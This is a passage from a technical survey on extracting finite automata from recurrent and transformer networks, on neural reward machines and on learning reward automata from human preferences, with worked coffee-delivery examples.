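Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU network on each of the seven Tomita languages and recovered the correct automaton every time, in under two seconds. They then trained networks on random automata with ten states and three symbols. For the GRU networks, average fidelity was at least 99.8% at every length tested, up to 1,000 symbols. The method recovered exactly the right language for 36 of the 54 networks trained on random automata, which included LSTMs. In one case it stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network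 poorly.

They also trained networks to recognise balanced brackets, which no finite automaton can do when nesting is unlimited. The extracted automata handled brackets up to eight levels deep and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When they replaced the search through hidden states with random sampling, fidelity fell to 87% for the GRU and 94% for the LSTM. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepted, although the GRU had made no mistakes on more than 44,000 training strings.

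The clearest failure was with an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Three of the first seven counterexamples were errors of this kind. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and time ran out during the next revision. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

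So extraction works best on networks that have already learned a simple rule. The 134-state automaton from the email test was unusable as a description of the network, but the test was still useful because it exposed mistakes that an ordinary test set had missed.

### Merging states with the help of the network

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract an automaton without equivalence queries. They choose a set of strings, build a prefix tree from them and use the network to label every prefix as accepted or rejected. They then merge two states if their labels match and the cosine similarity between the network's hidden states is above 0.99, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

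This could help Rahmani and Fu's algorithm, which in the garden example wrongly merged "only daisies" with the start. The sample of strings lacks the information to tell the two apart, but a network that had learned the difference would probably have distinct hidden states for them, and the similarity test would then block the merge.

With 300 strings, Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the correct automaton for Tomita languages 1 to 6 in every run. For language 7, they recovered it in three of five runs and averaged 99.6% accuracy. An older method that groups hidden states into clusters scored 57% on this language, about the same as guessing. The result depends on the similarity threshold. When they relaxed it to 0.5 on language 2, the algorithm merged too many states and produced an automaton that accepted only the empty string.

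They also found that extraction gets easier if the network keeps training after it has stopped making mistakes. On language 6, the network was perfect on the development strings after two passes through the training data. After 20 passes its accuracy was the same, but extracting the right automaton took far fewer strings.

The paper's tentative explanation is that longer training pushes the numbers in the hidden state towards −1 or 1. The hidden states then gather at the corners of a high-dimensional cube, which are separate points like the states of an automaton. With 100 numbers, two different corners have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 separates them.

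It's unclear whether continued training would help with human preferences. The networks had 100,000 training strings with correct labels for every prefix. A network that keeps training on a few hundred inconsistent comparisons may memorise the wrong answers. Early stopping is a common way to prevent that, but it might leave the hidden states too spread out to extract an automaton easily.

### Extraction from transformers

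A transformer doesn't update a hidden state from one step to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the vector that it computes just before its output. They also extend the method of Weiss and colleagues, which handles only accepting and rejecting, to any fixed list of output labels, so that it produces Moore machines. A reward model with more than two levels of reward would need this extension. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, also extract Moore machines, but from a recurrent network trained to predict language.

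Adriaensen and Maene trained small transformers on strings of 32 symbols, with the automaton's state as the label, and tested them on strings of 100. The table gives results for the last ten positions, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Transformer's accuracy | Automaton's fidelity | Correct machine extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the string start with 1? | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| Position in a two-square corridor | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
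| Position in a three-square corridor | 95% | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Repetitions of 01 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |

In the three-square corridor, extraction produced the correct automaton every time, although the transformer was wrong at 5% of these positions. The automaton captured the rule the transformer follows on short strings but not its errors on long ones, so inspecting the automaton alone would not have revealed those errors.

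On parity, the transformers failed on long strings, with 46% accuracy. Extraction finished within a quarter of a second in two of the three runs, but the extracted automata had an average fidelity of only 50%, so finishing quickly is not evidence that an automaton is faithful.

Adriaensen and Maene also found that transformers trained only on valid strings don't develop a state for strings that have already become invalid. A reward model might also lack such a state if its judges never see certain failures. For example, if no clip shows a broken plant, nothing in the training data teaches the network to record that the task is over once the plant breaks.

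According to Adriaensen and Maene, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from that network. They object that the automaton's states then correspond to the recurrent network's hidden states, not the transformer's. Any errors in the imitation would also carry over to the automaton.

### States that are there before training

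Even when an automaton matches the true process, the network may not have learned the automaton's states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit visible symbols. The study trained two-layer transformers to predict the symbols of four-state processes, sorted the transformers' internal vectors into four clusters, and measured how often one cluster followed another. The table shows the KL divergence between these frequencies and the true transition probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match.

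| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled cluster labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hardly at all | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols revealed the state clearly, an untrained transformer did almost as well as a trained one, so the clusters must have reflected structure in the input and the architecture rather than something learned. Training helped in the middle case. In the last case, the clusters were no better than shuffled labels, although the transformers' predictions were almost as good as possible. A network can therefore predict well without having states that this method can find.

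X also replaced a transformer's internal vector with one from another sequence. If clusters act as states, a vector from the same cluster should change the output less than one from a different cluster. The difference between the two effects was substantial when symbols were clear (0.227), smaller in the middle case (0.072) and tiny in the hardest (0.002).

An extraction from a reward model should include both checks. The check against an untrained network is especially important if the input consists of event labels, because an event such as "coffee" nearly determines the state by itself.

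### Automata with real-valued outputs

Rewards can take many values, so a weighted automaton may suit a reward model better than one that only accepts or rejects. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) summarises two ways to extract a weighted automaton from a network. Ayache and colleagues used spectral learning. Okudono and colleagues used regression on the network's hidden states to look for counterexamples, though their method has no theoretical guarantee. Both groups worked with language models, which output probabilities.

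Spectral learning starts from a table of values like the one that gave three states for the coffee task without the plant. A network can fill every cell with a number, which human comparisons can't do. The numbers won't be exact, so almost every new row will differ slightly from all the others. To handle this, spectral learning splits the table into components and keeps only the large ones.

For the coffee table, the three components have sizes of about 2.2, 0.8 and 0.6. If we add a row and a column and the network's values are off by at most 0.01, the additional component has a size of at most 0.04, so a cutoff of 0.1 still gives three states. This tolerance for small errors is an advantage over L*, although weighted automata are harder to read.

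### Learning a hidden Markov model first

*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2023) also fits a flexible model before deriving an automaton, but uses a hidden Markov model instead of a neural network. An agent explores a grid at random and observes its position, event labels and a reward of 1 when it completes the task. It doesn't observe its progress through the task, so the method treats the pair of position and progress as the model's hidden state.

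The method has three steps:

1. The Baum–Welch algorithm repeatedly estimates which hidden states the agent passed through and adjusts the transition probabilities to fit. It learns the grid first and then uses it as a starting point for learning the task.
2. A procedure called Cone Lumping derives the automaton. If two moves from the same hidden state produce the same label, they must lead to the same stage of the task, so it merges those stages.
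3. A final check removes labels that don't seem to matter. It merges the states that a label separates and keeps the change if the automaton still fits every recorded episode.

If a carpet surrounds the coffee machine, the agent always crosses the carpet before getting coffee, so no learner could tell from episodes in that building whether crossing the carpet is part of the task. The last step of the method assumes it isn't, but a person could settle this by answering one question.

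Abate and colleagues tested grids of up to 5 × 5 cells and automata of up to five states. Learning the Markov model took most of the time. Once it was ready, deriving the largest automaton took 0.43 seconds. An older method for finding automata did worse, failing to learn the five-state task within 150,000 seconds (about 42 hours) even on a 3 × 3 grid.

The agent has to complete the task fairly often by chance, so the researchers recommend episodes long enough for it to succeed 20% to 50% of the time. Learning from preferences would require a different version of the first step, because a comparison between two clips doesn't mark the exact moment of completion as the reward does.

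### "Fool's gold"

In the 1990s, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can produce states that the network doesn't have. Two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. A method that groups nearby hidden states assumes that they lead to similar future outputs, which can be false.

One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.6 becomes 0.2. The output is 0 if the result is below one half and 1 if it is above. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the outputs match for six steps, but at the seventh the numbers are 0.4 and 0.528, and the outputs differ. Using smaller regions doesn't help much, since halving the initial gap delays the split by only about one step. Kolen also simulated a recurrent network with three hidden units from 1,000 starting points, all within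 0.01 of a central point. By the seventh step, they lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth, they had spread across the network's whole range.

He also argues that the result depends on how the observer divides the space. He imagines checking a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and recording whether it is on the left or the right. The sequences from wheels of different speeds form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognize. With three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce a language in an even more complex class.

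Weiss and colleagues' method partly addresses this objection. L* separates two states only when some continuation makes the network behave differently, which fits Kolen's definition of a state. The algorithm may still make the opposite error and merge histories when the network's behavior after them differs only much later.

The drift that Early and colleagues found in their LSTM on the Key task shows how this could happen. After one step of waiting in the treasure zone without the key, the hidden state might still be in the "no key" region. Because the algorithm explores each region from only one hidden state, it could record a loop there and never follow the drift to the point where the network starts to give rewards. A person reading the automaton would see a correct rule, but the agent could still learn to wait in the treasure zone without the key.

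### No general test of equivalence

A better search can't solve this problem in general. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a probabilistic automaton is equivalent to a recurrent language model with ReLU units (a common type) and unlimited numerical precision. Such a network can simulate any computer program. They construct one that matches a one-state automaton while the simulated program runs and differs from it once the program stops. Checking equivalence would then mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible.

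Real networks have limited precision, so this result doesn't strictly apply to them. But a network with 100 hidden numbers of 32 bits each has up to 2³²⁰⁰ possible hidden states, far too many to check. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that even with limited precision and string length, it is NP-hard to decide whether the two models' probabilities differ by more than a given amount on some string.

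Random testing is still possible, and it takes little effort with a network. If an automaton made no errors on about 36,900 random strings, the sampling formula from REMAP would give 95% confidence that its fidelity is at least 99.99%. As with REMAP, though, a test on short random strings wouldn't reveal errors that appear only on long ones, such as the drift in the Key task.

### What a preference-trained reward model would need

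Nobody seems to have extracted an automaton from a reward model trained on preferences. *RLAF* does the reverse: it starts with an automaton and produces a reward model. The studies above therefore offer only indirect evidence of what such an extraction would require.

Extracting an automaton with L* would require a list of events, because L* builds its queries by adding one symbol at a time, while the networks of Early and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues take raw states and actions as input. The simplest solution is to train the reward model on event labels from the start. Otherwise, researchers would have to find or simulate a trajectory for each event sequence. Two trajectories with the same events could then get different rewards, perhaps because one includes a detour, and no automaton that reads only the events could match the network on both.

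The rewards would also have to fall into a limited number of bins, because a Moore machine has a fixed list of outputs. It makes sense to bin the reward at each step rather than the running total, which can grow without limit if the agent keeps delivering coffee. Each network would need its own bins, because a reward of 0 has no fixed meaning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to the reward at every step doesn't change any predictions for segments of equal length.

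A bigger problem is that REMAP finds states by identifying sequences that are equally good, and a network almost never gives two sequences exactly the same real-valued score. A network would otherwise suit REMAP well as a teacher. Its scores put all sequences in a single order, so its answers never contradict each other, and it can also supply the values of counterexamples.

For example, the first nine sequences that REMAP compares in the coffee task are equally good to a person, but a network might give them rewards of 0.003, −0.011, 0.007 and so on. REMAP would then treat each one as a separate state, compare their continuations, and find new values there too, so the table might never close.

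The obvious fix, counting two rewards as equal if they differ by less than 0.1, can fail because this relation isn't transitive. If three sequences have rewards of 0.00, 0.08 and 0.16, the first counts as equal to the second and the second to the third, but the first counts as worse than the third. REMAP would merge all three and then reach a contradiction.

Fixed bins avoid the contradiction, because two rewards count as equal exactly when they fall into the same bin. But two nearly identical rewards can fall on opposite sides of a boundary. If the boundary is at 0.1 and the reward for waiting rises from 0.099 to 0.101, the automaton gains a state that doesn't match any distinction the judge makes. Boundaries therefore belong in gaps between the rewards. If uneventful steps earn between −0.05 and 0.08 and deliveries earn between 0.9 and 1.1, a single boundary at 0.5 works well. If there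 are no gaps, a weighted automaton is probably a better choice.

Once the rewards are in bins, comparisons are unnecessary because the extended L* of Adriaensen and Maene can use the bin labels directly. These labels give more information than an ordering.

Even with good bins, the network may not behave like a small automaton. The successful extractions above used networks trained on thousands of exact labels, which provide far more information than a typical set of human comparisons. The Preference Transformer also has a 100-step window, so a faithful automaton would have to count the steps since the agent fetched the coffee, which takes about 100 states. The simple automaton with one state for "carrying coffee" would match the network less closely but would be closer to what the person wanted.

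### Auditing the network or replacing it

In an audit, the network still provides the agent's rewards and the automaton describes the network, so the automaton must be faithful to it. The correct machine for the three-square corridor was a poor audit because it did not show the transformer's errors. A fault that appears in the automaton is easy to confirm by running the same sequence through the network. If no fault appears, the network may still have one. The counterexamples found during extraction can be more useful than the finished automaton, as "25.net" was.

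The alternative is to discard the network and use the automaton to reward the agent. Kolen exempts this case from his criticism because the network is then only a means of designing a finite-state machine, so its actual dynamics may not matter. The automaton still has to agree with the person, which researchers could test by holding back some human comparisons, adding up the automaton's rewards for each segment and checking how often the totals predict the person's choice. A person could also correct the table by hand, for example by removing a reward for delivering coffee after breaking the plant. When the automaton supplies the reward, the labelling function has to work throughout the agent's training, not just during extraction.

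Fidelity to the network and agreement with the person are related, but one measure can't replace the other. Suppose a network agrees with a person about whether a sequence is acceptable for 90% of sequences. An automaton with 99% fidelity to the network will agree with the person on between 89% and 91% of sequences. With 80% fidelity, the range is 70% to 90%, so the automaton could still agree with the person as often as the network does.

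An average can also be misleading for both uses, because an agent is trained to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. If 1% of sequences wrongly earn a reward and are easier than the real task, a well-trained agent may produce almost nothing but those sequences. The held-back comparisons should therefore include clips from agents trained on the automaton's rewards, as well as clips from the original data.

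## Automata trained by gradient descent from raw observations

In a neural reward machine, the automaton's transition table is part of the network, and gradient descent adjusts it directly. The automaton therefore can't differ from the network, as an extracted automaton can. The network can also learn to recognise events in positions or images through the same training, which might remove the need for a hand-written labelling function.

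### How a neural reward machine works

Gradient descent improves a model through many small changes. An ordinary reward machine doesn't allow small changes, because each entry in its table names exactly one next state. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, therefore replaced the definite entries with probabilities. They still gave the model the correct machine and trained only the part that recognises events. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, made the machine trainable too. At each step t, their model does three things:

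1. An event network f reads the raw state sₜ, such as an image, and assigns a probability pₜ(e) to each event e. The model assumes that exactly one event happens per step, with "nothing" counting as an event.
2. The model holds a distribution qₜ over the machine's states. Every event has a matrix Tₑ with the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and the model averages over the events that may have happened.
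3. A matrix R gives the probability of each possible reward in each machine state.

In symbols:

pₜ = softmax(f(sₜ) / τ)

qₜ = Σₑ pₜ(e) · qₜ₋₁Tₑ

r̃ₜ = qₜR

The result r̃ₜ is a distribution over the possible rewards. The rows of Tₑ and R are also softmaxes of trainable numbers divided by the temperature τ.

This example uses the four-state version of the coffee task, without the plant and with the office right next to the coffee machine. The transition table is already correct, but the event network's predictions are still uncertain. At step 1 it gives "coffee" a probability of 0.9 and "nothing" 0.1. At step 2 it gives "office" 0.8 and "nothing" 0.2.

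| | No coffee yet | Carrying coffee | Just delivered | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0 |

The 0.72 is 0.9 × 0.8, the chance that the agent fetched coffee and then reached the office. Only "just delivered" gives a reward of 1, so the expected reward at step 2 is 0.72. If the true reward was 1, training raises both probabilities. Raising "coffee" at step 1 from 0.9 to 0.95 lifts the expected reward to 0.76. A reward at the office can therefore train the network to recognize a coffee machine, even though the agent received no reward at the machine.

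### Lowering the temperature

The temperature τ controls how close a table of probabilities comes to being an automaton. Suppose the trainable numbers for one row are 0, 2, 0 and 0. The second state then gets a probability of 71% at τ = 1, 95% at τ = 0.5, and almost 100% at τ = 0.1.

The difference matters in long episodes. If the machine has a 95% chance of staying in "carrying coffee" at each uneventful step, it has about an even chance of leaving that state within 13 steps.

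Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, start at τ = 1 and multiply the temperature by 0.999 after every pass through the training data. They warn that starting at a low temperature can prevent the model from learning properly, presumably because a nearly definite table hardly responds to small changes. After training, they read off the automaton at a temperature close to zero and merge equivalent states with a standard algorithm. They trained for at most 200 passes, which lowers the temperature only to about 0.82, so most of the sharpening must have come from the trainable numbers growing further apart. Dewidar and Umili list a single temperature of 0.5 and don't report a schedule, so their tables may have stayed soft.

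### Learning the events and the automaton together

Dewidar and Umili tested their model in a small grid world inspired by Minecraft, with items such as a pickaxe, a door and lava. The agent observes its coordinates in the map environment and a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the grid in the image environment. Neither observation shows which items the agent has already visited.

Dewidar and Umili ran each method five times on each of eight tasks, which fall into two classes. In the first class, the agent must visit two or three items, in any order or in a set order. The second class adds one or two items that the agent must always avoid. The model had five events and either 5 or 30 machine states.

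While the agent explored, the model was regularly retrained to predict the rewards the agent had received. The agent then chose its actions based on the raw state and qₜ. The baseline agent used the same learning algorithm but had a two-layer LSTM as its memory.

The neural reward machine generally earned more reward during training, and its lead was clearest on tasks with items to avoid. Dewidar and Umili suggest that touching a forbidden item helps the model learn because the penalty is immediate and unambiguous. Results were similar with coordinates and images as input, and with 5 and 30 machine states.

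That last result is odd because visiting three items in any order has eight possible stages, one for each combination of items visited so far, and a five-state machine can't keep track of them all. The agent may have succeeded because it can always visit the items in the same order, which has only four stages. Either way, a high reward doesn't show that the model found the right automaton. The paper reports only training reward curves and doesn't check the learned tables or whether the learned events match the items.

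### From this experiment to human preferences

The experiment differs from preference learning in three important ways.

The model learned from the true reward at every step. A human judge doesn't supply this, and someone who already had it wouldn't need a reward model. The agent also trained on the true reward and used the machine only as memory, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent can learn from rewards that the machine predicts.

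The baseline was only one kind of recurrent policy, not a recurrent reward model like the LSTM of Early and colleagues. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) compared several recurrent policies on a task in which the agent must discover an invisible path and remember it. When the agent was rewarded for each step of progress along the path, an LSTM succeeded 26% of the time and RetNet, a newer design, succeeded 75% of the time. When the agent was rewarded only at the end, the success rates were 14% and 16%. So a method that beats an LSTM may not beat other recurrent networks, and a weak training signal can hide the differences between designs.

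Dewidar and Umili also gave the model the number of events, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If that number were too low, the model would have to treat two different events as the same. A number that is too high may be less harmful, but Dewidar and Umili didn't test either case.

### A loss for comparisons

Nobody seems to have trained a neural reward machine on comparisons, so what follows is a proposal. Dewidar and Umili's model chooses among reward values that the agent has already seen. A judge's comparisons don't reveal any values, so we replace R with a vector v that holds one trainable number for each machine state. The score of a segment is then

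R̂(σ) = Σₜ qₜ · v

Putting this score into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for a pair in which the judge chose σ¹:

−log P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = log(1 + exp(R̂(σ²) − R̂(σ¹)))

Writing P for P(σ¹ ≻ σ²), the gradient of this loss with respect to any parameter θ, whether in the event network, the transition matrices or v, is

−(1 − P) × [∂R̂(σ¹)/∂θ − ∂R̂(σ²)/∂θ]

Every operation in the model is differentiable, so nothing else has to change.

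In the coffee example, the segment that visits the coffee machine before the office scores 0.72. If the agent visits the office first, with the same event probabilities for each place, the automaton never reaches "just delivered" and the segment scores 0. The predicted probability that the correct order is preferred is 67%, and the loss is 0.40. With perfect event recognition, these would be 73% and 0.31.

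### One answer instead of 200 rewards

A comparison of two 100-step clips provides one label for 200 step rewards. Training on step rewards directly would tie each prediction error to a particular step, but in a comparison the same factor 1 − P multiplies the gradient for every step of both clips. The model therefore needs many pairs to learn which steps mattered.

Comparisons also leave more incorrect rules consistent with the data than step rewards do. For example, a machine that ignores coffee and rewards reaching the office at any time after the first step would explain the judge's answer equally well. With step rewards, one episode refutes this machine if the agent reaches the office after the first step without coffee and gets no reward. With comparisons, the judge has to see such an episode paired with another that gets no reward and call them equally good.

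Umili and colleagues found that events were hard to learn, even with step rewards, when the agent earned a reward only for completing the task. In the task of visiting the pickaxe, the lava and the door, a success shows only that the last observation was one of the three items, and a failure gives no useful feedback. They therefore gave the agent partial rewards that grew as it got closer to completing the task.

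A judge might supply similar information by preferring a clip of the agent fetching coffee to one of it doing nothing. But the model is a Moore machine, so it would have to represent this preference by rewarding every step spent in the "carrying coffee" state. Even at 0.1 per step, an agent could earn more by holding the coffee for 20 steps than by delivering it for a reward of 1. A Mealy machine would avoid this problem.

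Wrong answers from the judge also have a strong effect late in training, because the gradient is large when the model confidently disagrees with the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that the gradient is largest for pairs with similar scores and vanishes as the model becomes confident, which is true only of pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the judge. If the model is 95% sure of the right answer for every pair, a single wrong answer has a gradient factor of 0.95, as much as 19 correct answers with 0.05 each. This works against sharp transitions, so sharpening them may depend more on the falling temperature.

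The best reason for optimism is DeepDFA, which also learns from very little feedback per sequence. Umili and Capobianco gave it strings of up to 30 symbols (50 for the largest automata), each labeled only "accepted" or "rejected". It recovered automata of the right size for all seven Tomita languages and classified strings of 90 symbols perfectly. With 1% of the labels wrong, it did just as well, while an exact method that must fit every label ran out of memory on five of the seven. On one of the languages, DeepDFA tolerated up to 15% wrong labels.

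It learned less compact automata when the targets were larger and random. With 1% wrong labels and three symbols, it averaged 37 states for automata that had 10, though its accuracy was still 95%. It also needed many spare states during training. For one automaton with 20 states, it worked best with at least 70 available.

However, DeepDFA was given the correct symbols, and it learned from labels marking each string as acceptable or not, which provide more information than comparisons. A sensible first experiment would therefore supply the events and learn only the automaton from comparisons, perhaps on the Key task of Early and colleagues, where the true rule is known. If that failed, learning the events as well would be very unlikely to work.

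### When event detectors make mistakes

Recognising events probably takes more effort than any other part of the symbolic approach. A small automaton takes a few minutes to write down, but a reliable detector for "coffee" in camera images may need thousands of labelled examples. Comparisons of whole clips are a very indirect way to train such a detector.

If existing detectors make mistakes, a learner can account for their error rates. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called Prob-IRM. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended it from grid worlds to continuous environments.

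One of their examples shows why a detector's accuracy can be misleading. An office has 108 cells, two of which contain coffee machines. The coffee detector is right 99% of the time, both when there is a coffee machine and when there isn't. If it reports "coffee" and the agent could equally well be in any cell, the probability that there really is a coffee machine is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

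Coffee machines are so rare that false alarms from the other 106 cells make up about a third of all reports. For 95% of reports to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. An agent that has learned to look for coffee will visit the machines more often, so a report becomes more likely to be correct as training goes on.

Prob-IRM turns each recording into several possible event sequences by sampling events according to these probabilities. A logic-based learner then searches for a small machine that explains most of the sequences, penalizing each one left unexplained. Because the learner can leave some sequences unexplained, it doesn't add states to account for every false alarm. But it can also treat a rare, genuine event as noise, so the method generates extra examples from its current machine to preserve what it has already learned.

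The method assumes that:

- the list of events is complete, and the detectors' error rates are known;
- given the detectors' reports, the events are independent of each other;
- the learner knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, ended in failure or remained incomplete.

Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this last piece of information. The supervisor would then be judging every episode, which provides more information than a comparison does. Under these assumptions, agents trained with Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than agents with a recurrent network, at various noise levels.

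### Labels from a vision-language model

*RM-VLM* uses a language model to write the list of events and the reward machine from a description of the task and the environment. Instead of training a detector for each event, it uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to label when each event occurs in a set of recordings. Running this model at every step would be too slow while an agent is learning, so a smaller network learns to imitate its labels.

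This division of labour is useful because vision-language models that score a sequence of images can be biased towards later images, even if the agent has made no progress. Here the model only has to recognise what is in an image, and the machine tracks the order.

The machine can also help correct the labels. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of "drawer open" has no effect while the machine's state is "locked". *RM-VLM* also uses knowledge about which events occur together. For instance, every object with a shape has a colour, so a report of a shape without a colour is suspicious.

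*RM-VLM* assumes that the task and its physical constraints can be described in words, and that the vision-language model can recognise the events. The researchers estimate the model's error rates by comparing its labels with the true ones on some of the recordings, so they still need some labelled data. In grid navigation, robotic manipulation and 3D object collection, *RM-VLM* had consistently higher success rates than earlier reward methods based on vision-language models.

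This method uses no human comparisons. It works for a preference that someone can put into a sentence, but people often use comparisons because they can't say exactly what they want. The two could work together, with the vision-language model supplying the events and comparisons determining the machine or correcting its rewards.

### Learning from behaviour without any labels

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn both the labelling function and the machine from the behaviour of an agent that already does the task well, without seeing any events or rewards. If the agent acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. In the toy building, a skilled agent in the hallway turns west at first and east once it has coffee, so the machine must distinguish the two situations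 even if nobody has defined "coffee".

Each such pair of histories becomes a constraint. A solver then looks for an assignment of labels to cells, together with a transition table, that satisfies all the constraints. Shehab and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider histories of length

|S| × u²

where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. Longer histories can't rule out any further solutions.

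For the toy building, with four cells and at most three machine states, the bound is 36. But if every move takes the agent to a neighbouring cell, there are already 3¹⁸ (about 387 million) walks of 36 moves from the hallway. This explains why they also developed an active version, which requests extensions of selected trajectories instead of collecting every trajectory.

The method assumes a finite environment with known transition probabilities, a limit on the size of the machine, and knowledge of how likely the agent is to take each action after each history. The agent must also be optimal, apart from a specified amount of randomness, and for many tasks that people want to teach by comparison, no such agent exists yet. Even when all these assumptions hold, the method can identify the machine only up to differences that don't affect the agent's behaviour. The demonstrations are all in grid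 worlds.

### Can people read events without names?

The table of a fully learned machine might show that "event 3" leads from state 0 to state 1 and that "event 1" then earns a reward. A person can see that the order matters, but can't tell whether the rule is about coffee. The numbering is also arbitrary. Swapping two events' numbers along with their transition matrices doesn't change the model's predictions, so no amount of feedback can determine which event should be called "coffee".

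Knowing the automaton in advance helps but leaves some ambiguity. Umili and colleagues counted the ways of renaming the five events that leave the rewards unchanged for every possible sequence. Of the 3,125 possible renamings, including the correct one, an average of 27.3 did so for tasks in the first class and 6 for tasks in the second.

In one task, the agent has to visit two items in either order. The model can swap those two items and give each of the three irrelevant events any of three names, which makes 2 × 3³ = 54 renamings. In another, the agent has to visit two items in a set order and a third at any time. Only the two irrelevant events are interchangeable there, which leaves four renamings. Most of this confusion is harmless for the original task, but it becomes a problem when somebody reuses the detectors for another task, such as one in which the pickaxe is still a goal but the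 lava is now a hazard.

A person could name the events after training by looking at examples. In the map environment, colouring each cell by its most likely event would probably be enough. With images, the person could look at frames that the network assigns to the same event and name the event if the frames have something in common.

The name could still be wrong. In the building where a carpet surrounds the coffee machine, the network may have learned to recognise the carpet. The person would see the coffee machine in the frames and write "coffee". The table would look correct even though the agent earned its reward by crossing the carpet. A reader would at least be suspicious of an unnamed event. Testing the name would require showing the network each object without the other.

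If a learned event has no name, people can read the automaton's structure but not its meaning, and if the event is given a name, someone has to check that the name is right. It may be better to use ready-made detectors for events that people can already name and have the model learn only one or two more. If the reward turned out to depend on one of these learned events, a person would have only that one to identify.

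## An automaton that supplies the preferences for a learned reward

*RLAF*, by Mahyar Alinejad and colleagues, starts with a correct automaton and learns the rewards, whereas neural reward machines learn an automaton from rewards. A program runs pairs of trajectories through the automaton, which replaces the human judge, and ranks them. The method then fits a reward function to the rankings.

Alinejad and colleagues use the automaton to rank trajectories, although they could turn it directly into a reward machine by assigning numbers to its transitions. They argue that choosing those numbers is the hard part. Badly chosen rewards can lead to unintended behaviour, whereas a ranking only has to put trajectories in the right order.

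### Ranking by subgoals and distance

The first scoring rule is

score(τ) = w_s × N_s(τ) − w_d × d(τ)

Here N_s is the number of subgoals that the agent completed in the right order, and d is the distance from its final position to the next subgoal, or to the final goal if it has completed all the subgoals. The weight w_s should be much larger than w_d. The paper doesn't give their values, so this example uses w_s = 10 and w_d = 1.

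In the coffee task, the subgoals are the coffee machine and then the office, which is also the final goal. Segment A visits them in that order and ends in the hallway, one cell from the office, so it scores 20 − 1 = 19. In segment B, the first visit to the office doesn't count because the agent has no coffee. B completes one subgoal and also ends one cell from the office, so it scores 10 − 1 = 9 and ranks below A.

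For subgoals always to outweigh distance, w_s must be larger than w_d times the longest possible distance. A w_s of 10 is too small for an 8 × 8 grid, where two cells can be 14 steps apart. An agent with coffee that is 14 steps from the office would score −4, below the −1 of an agent that is one step from the coffee machine and has never reached it. The rule therefore needs some calibration, though a large enough weight is easy to choose.

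The rule also does not penalize damage. An agent that fetches coffee and then breaks the plant scores 8, the same as an agent that fetches coffee and stays at the machine, because both have completed one subgoal and end two steps from the office. The tie provides no signal for training the reward function. None of the six tasks in the paper seems to include an irreversible mistake like this one.

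### Ranking with a teacher's values

The second rule uses a teacher, which is an agent already trained on the same task in a simpler environment. The teacher has learned a Q-value, or expected future reward, for each action. For every automaton state q and event σ, Alinejad and colleagues average the values of the teacher's actions that caused that transition. A trajectory's score is the sum of these averages:

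score(τ) = Σₜ Q(qₜ, σₜ)

The averages depend only on the automaton, so they can transfer to a larger map. *Automaton Distillation* (Nwaorgu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2026) presents this kind of transfer as a standalone method. But the teacher has to learn its values from some numeric reward, so someone still has to choose the numbers at an earlier step.

Adding up Q-values is also risky, because each one already includes the rewards still to come. For example, a teacher could be trained in the toy building with a reward of 1 for each subgoal, −0.1 for every other step and a discount factor of 0.9. Delivering the coffee then has a Q-value of 1. Walking back to the hallway with the coffee has a Q-value of −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.80, and fetching it has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 1.72. The other values are calculated the same way.

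| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | coffee, 1.72 | none, 0.80 | office, 1.00 | none, 0 | 3.52 |
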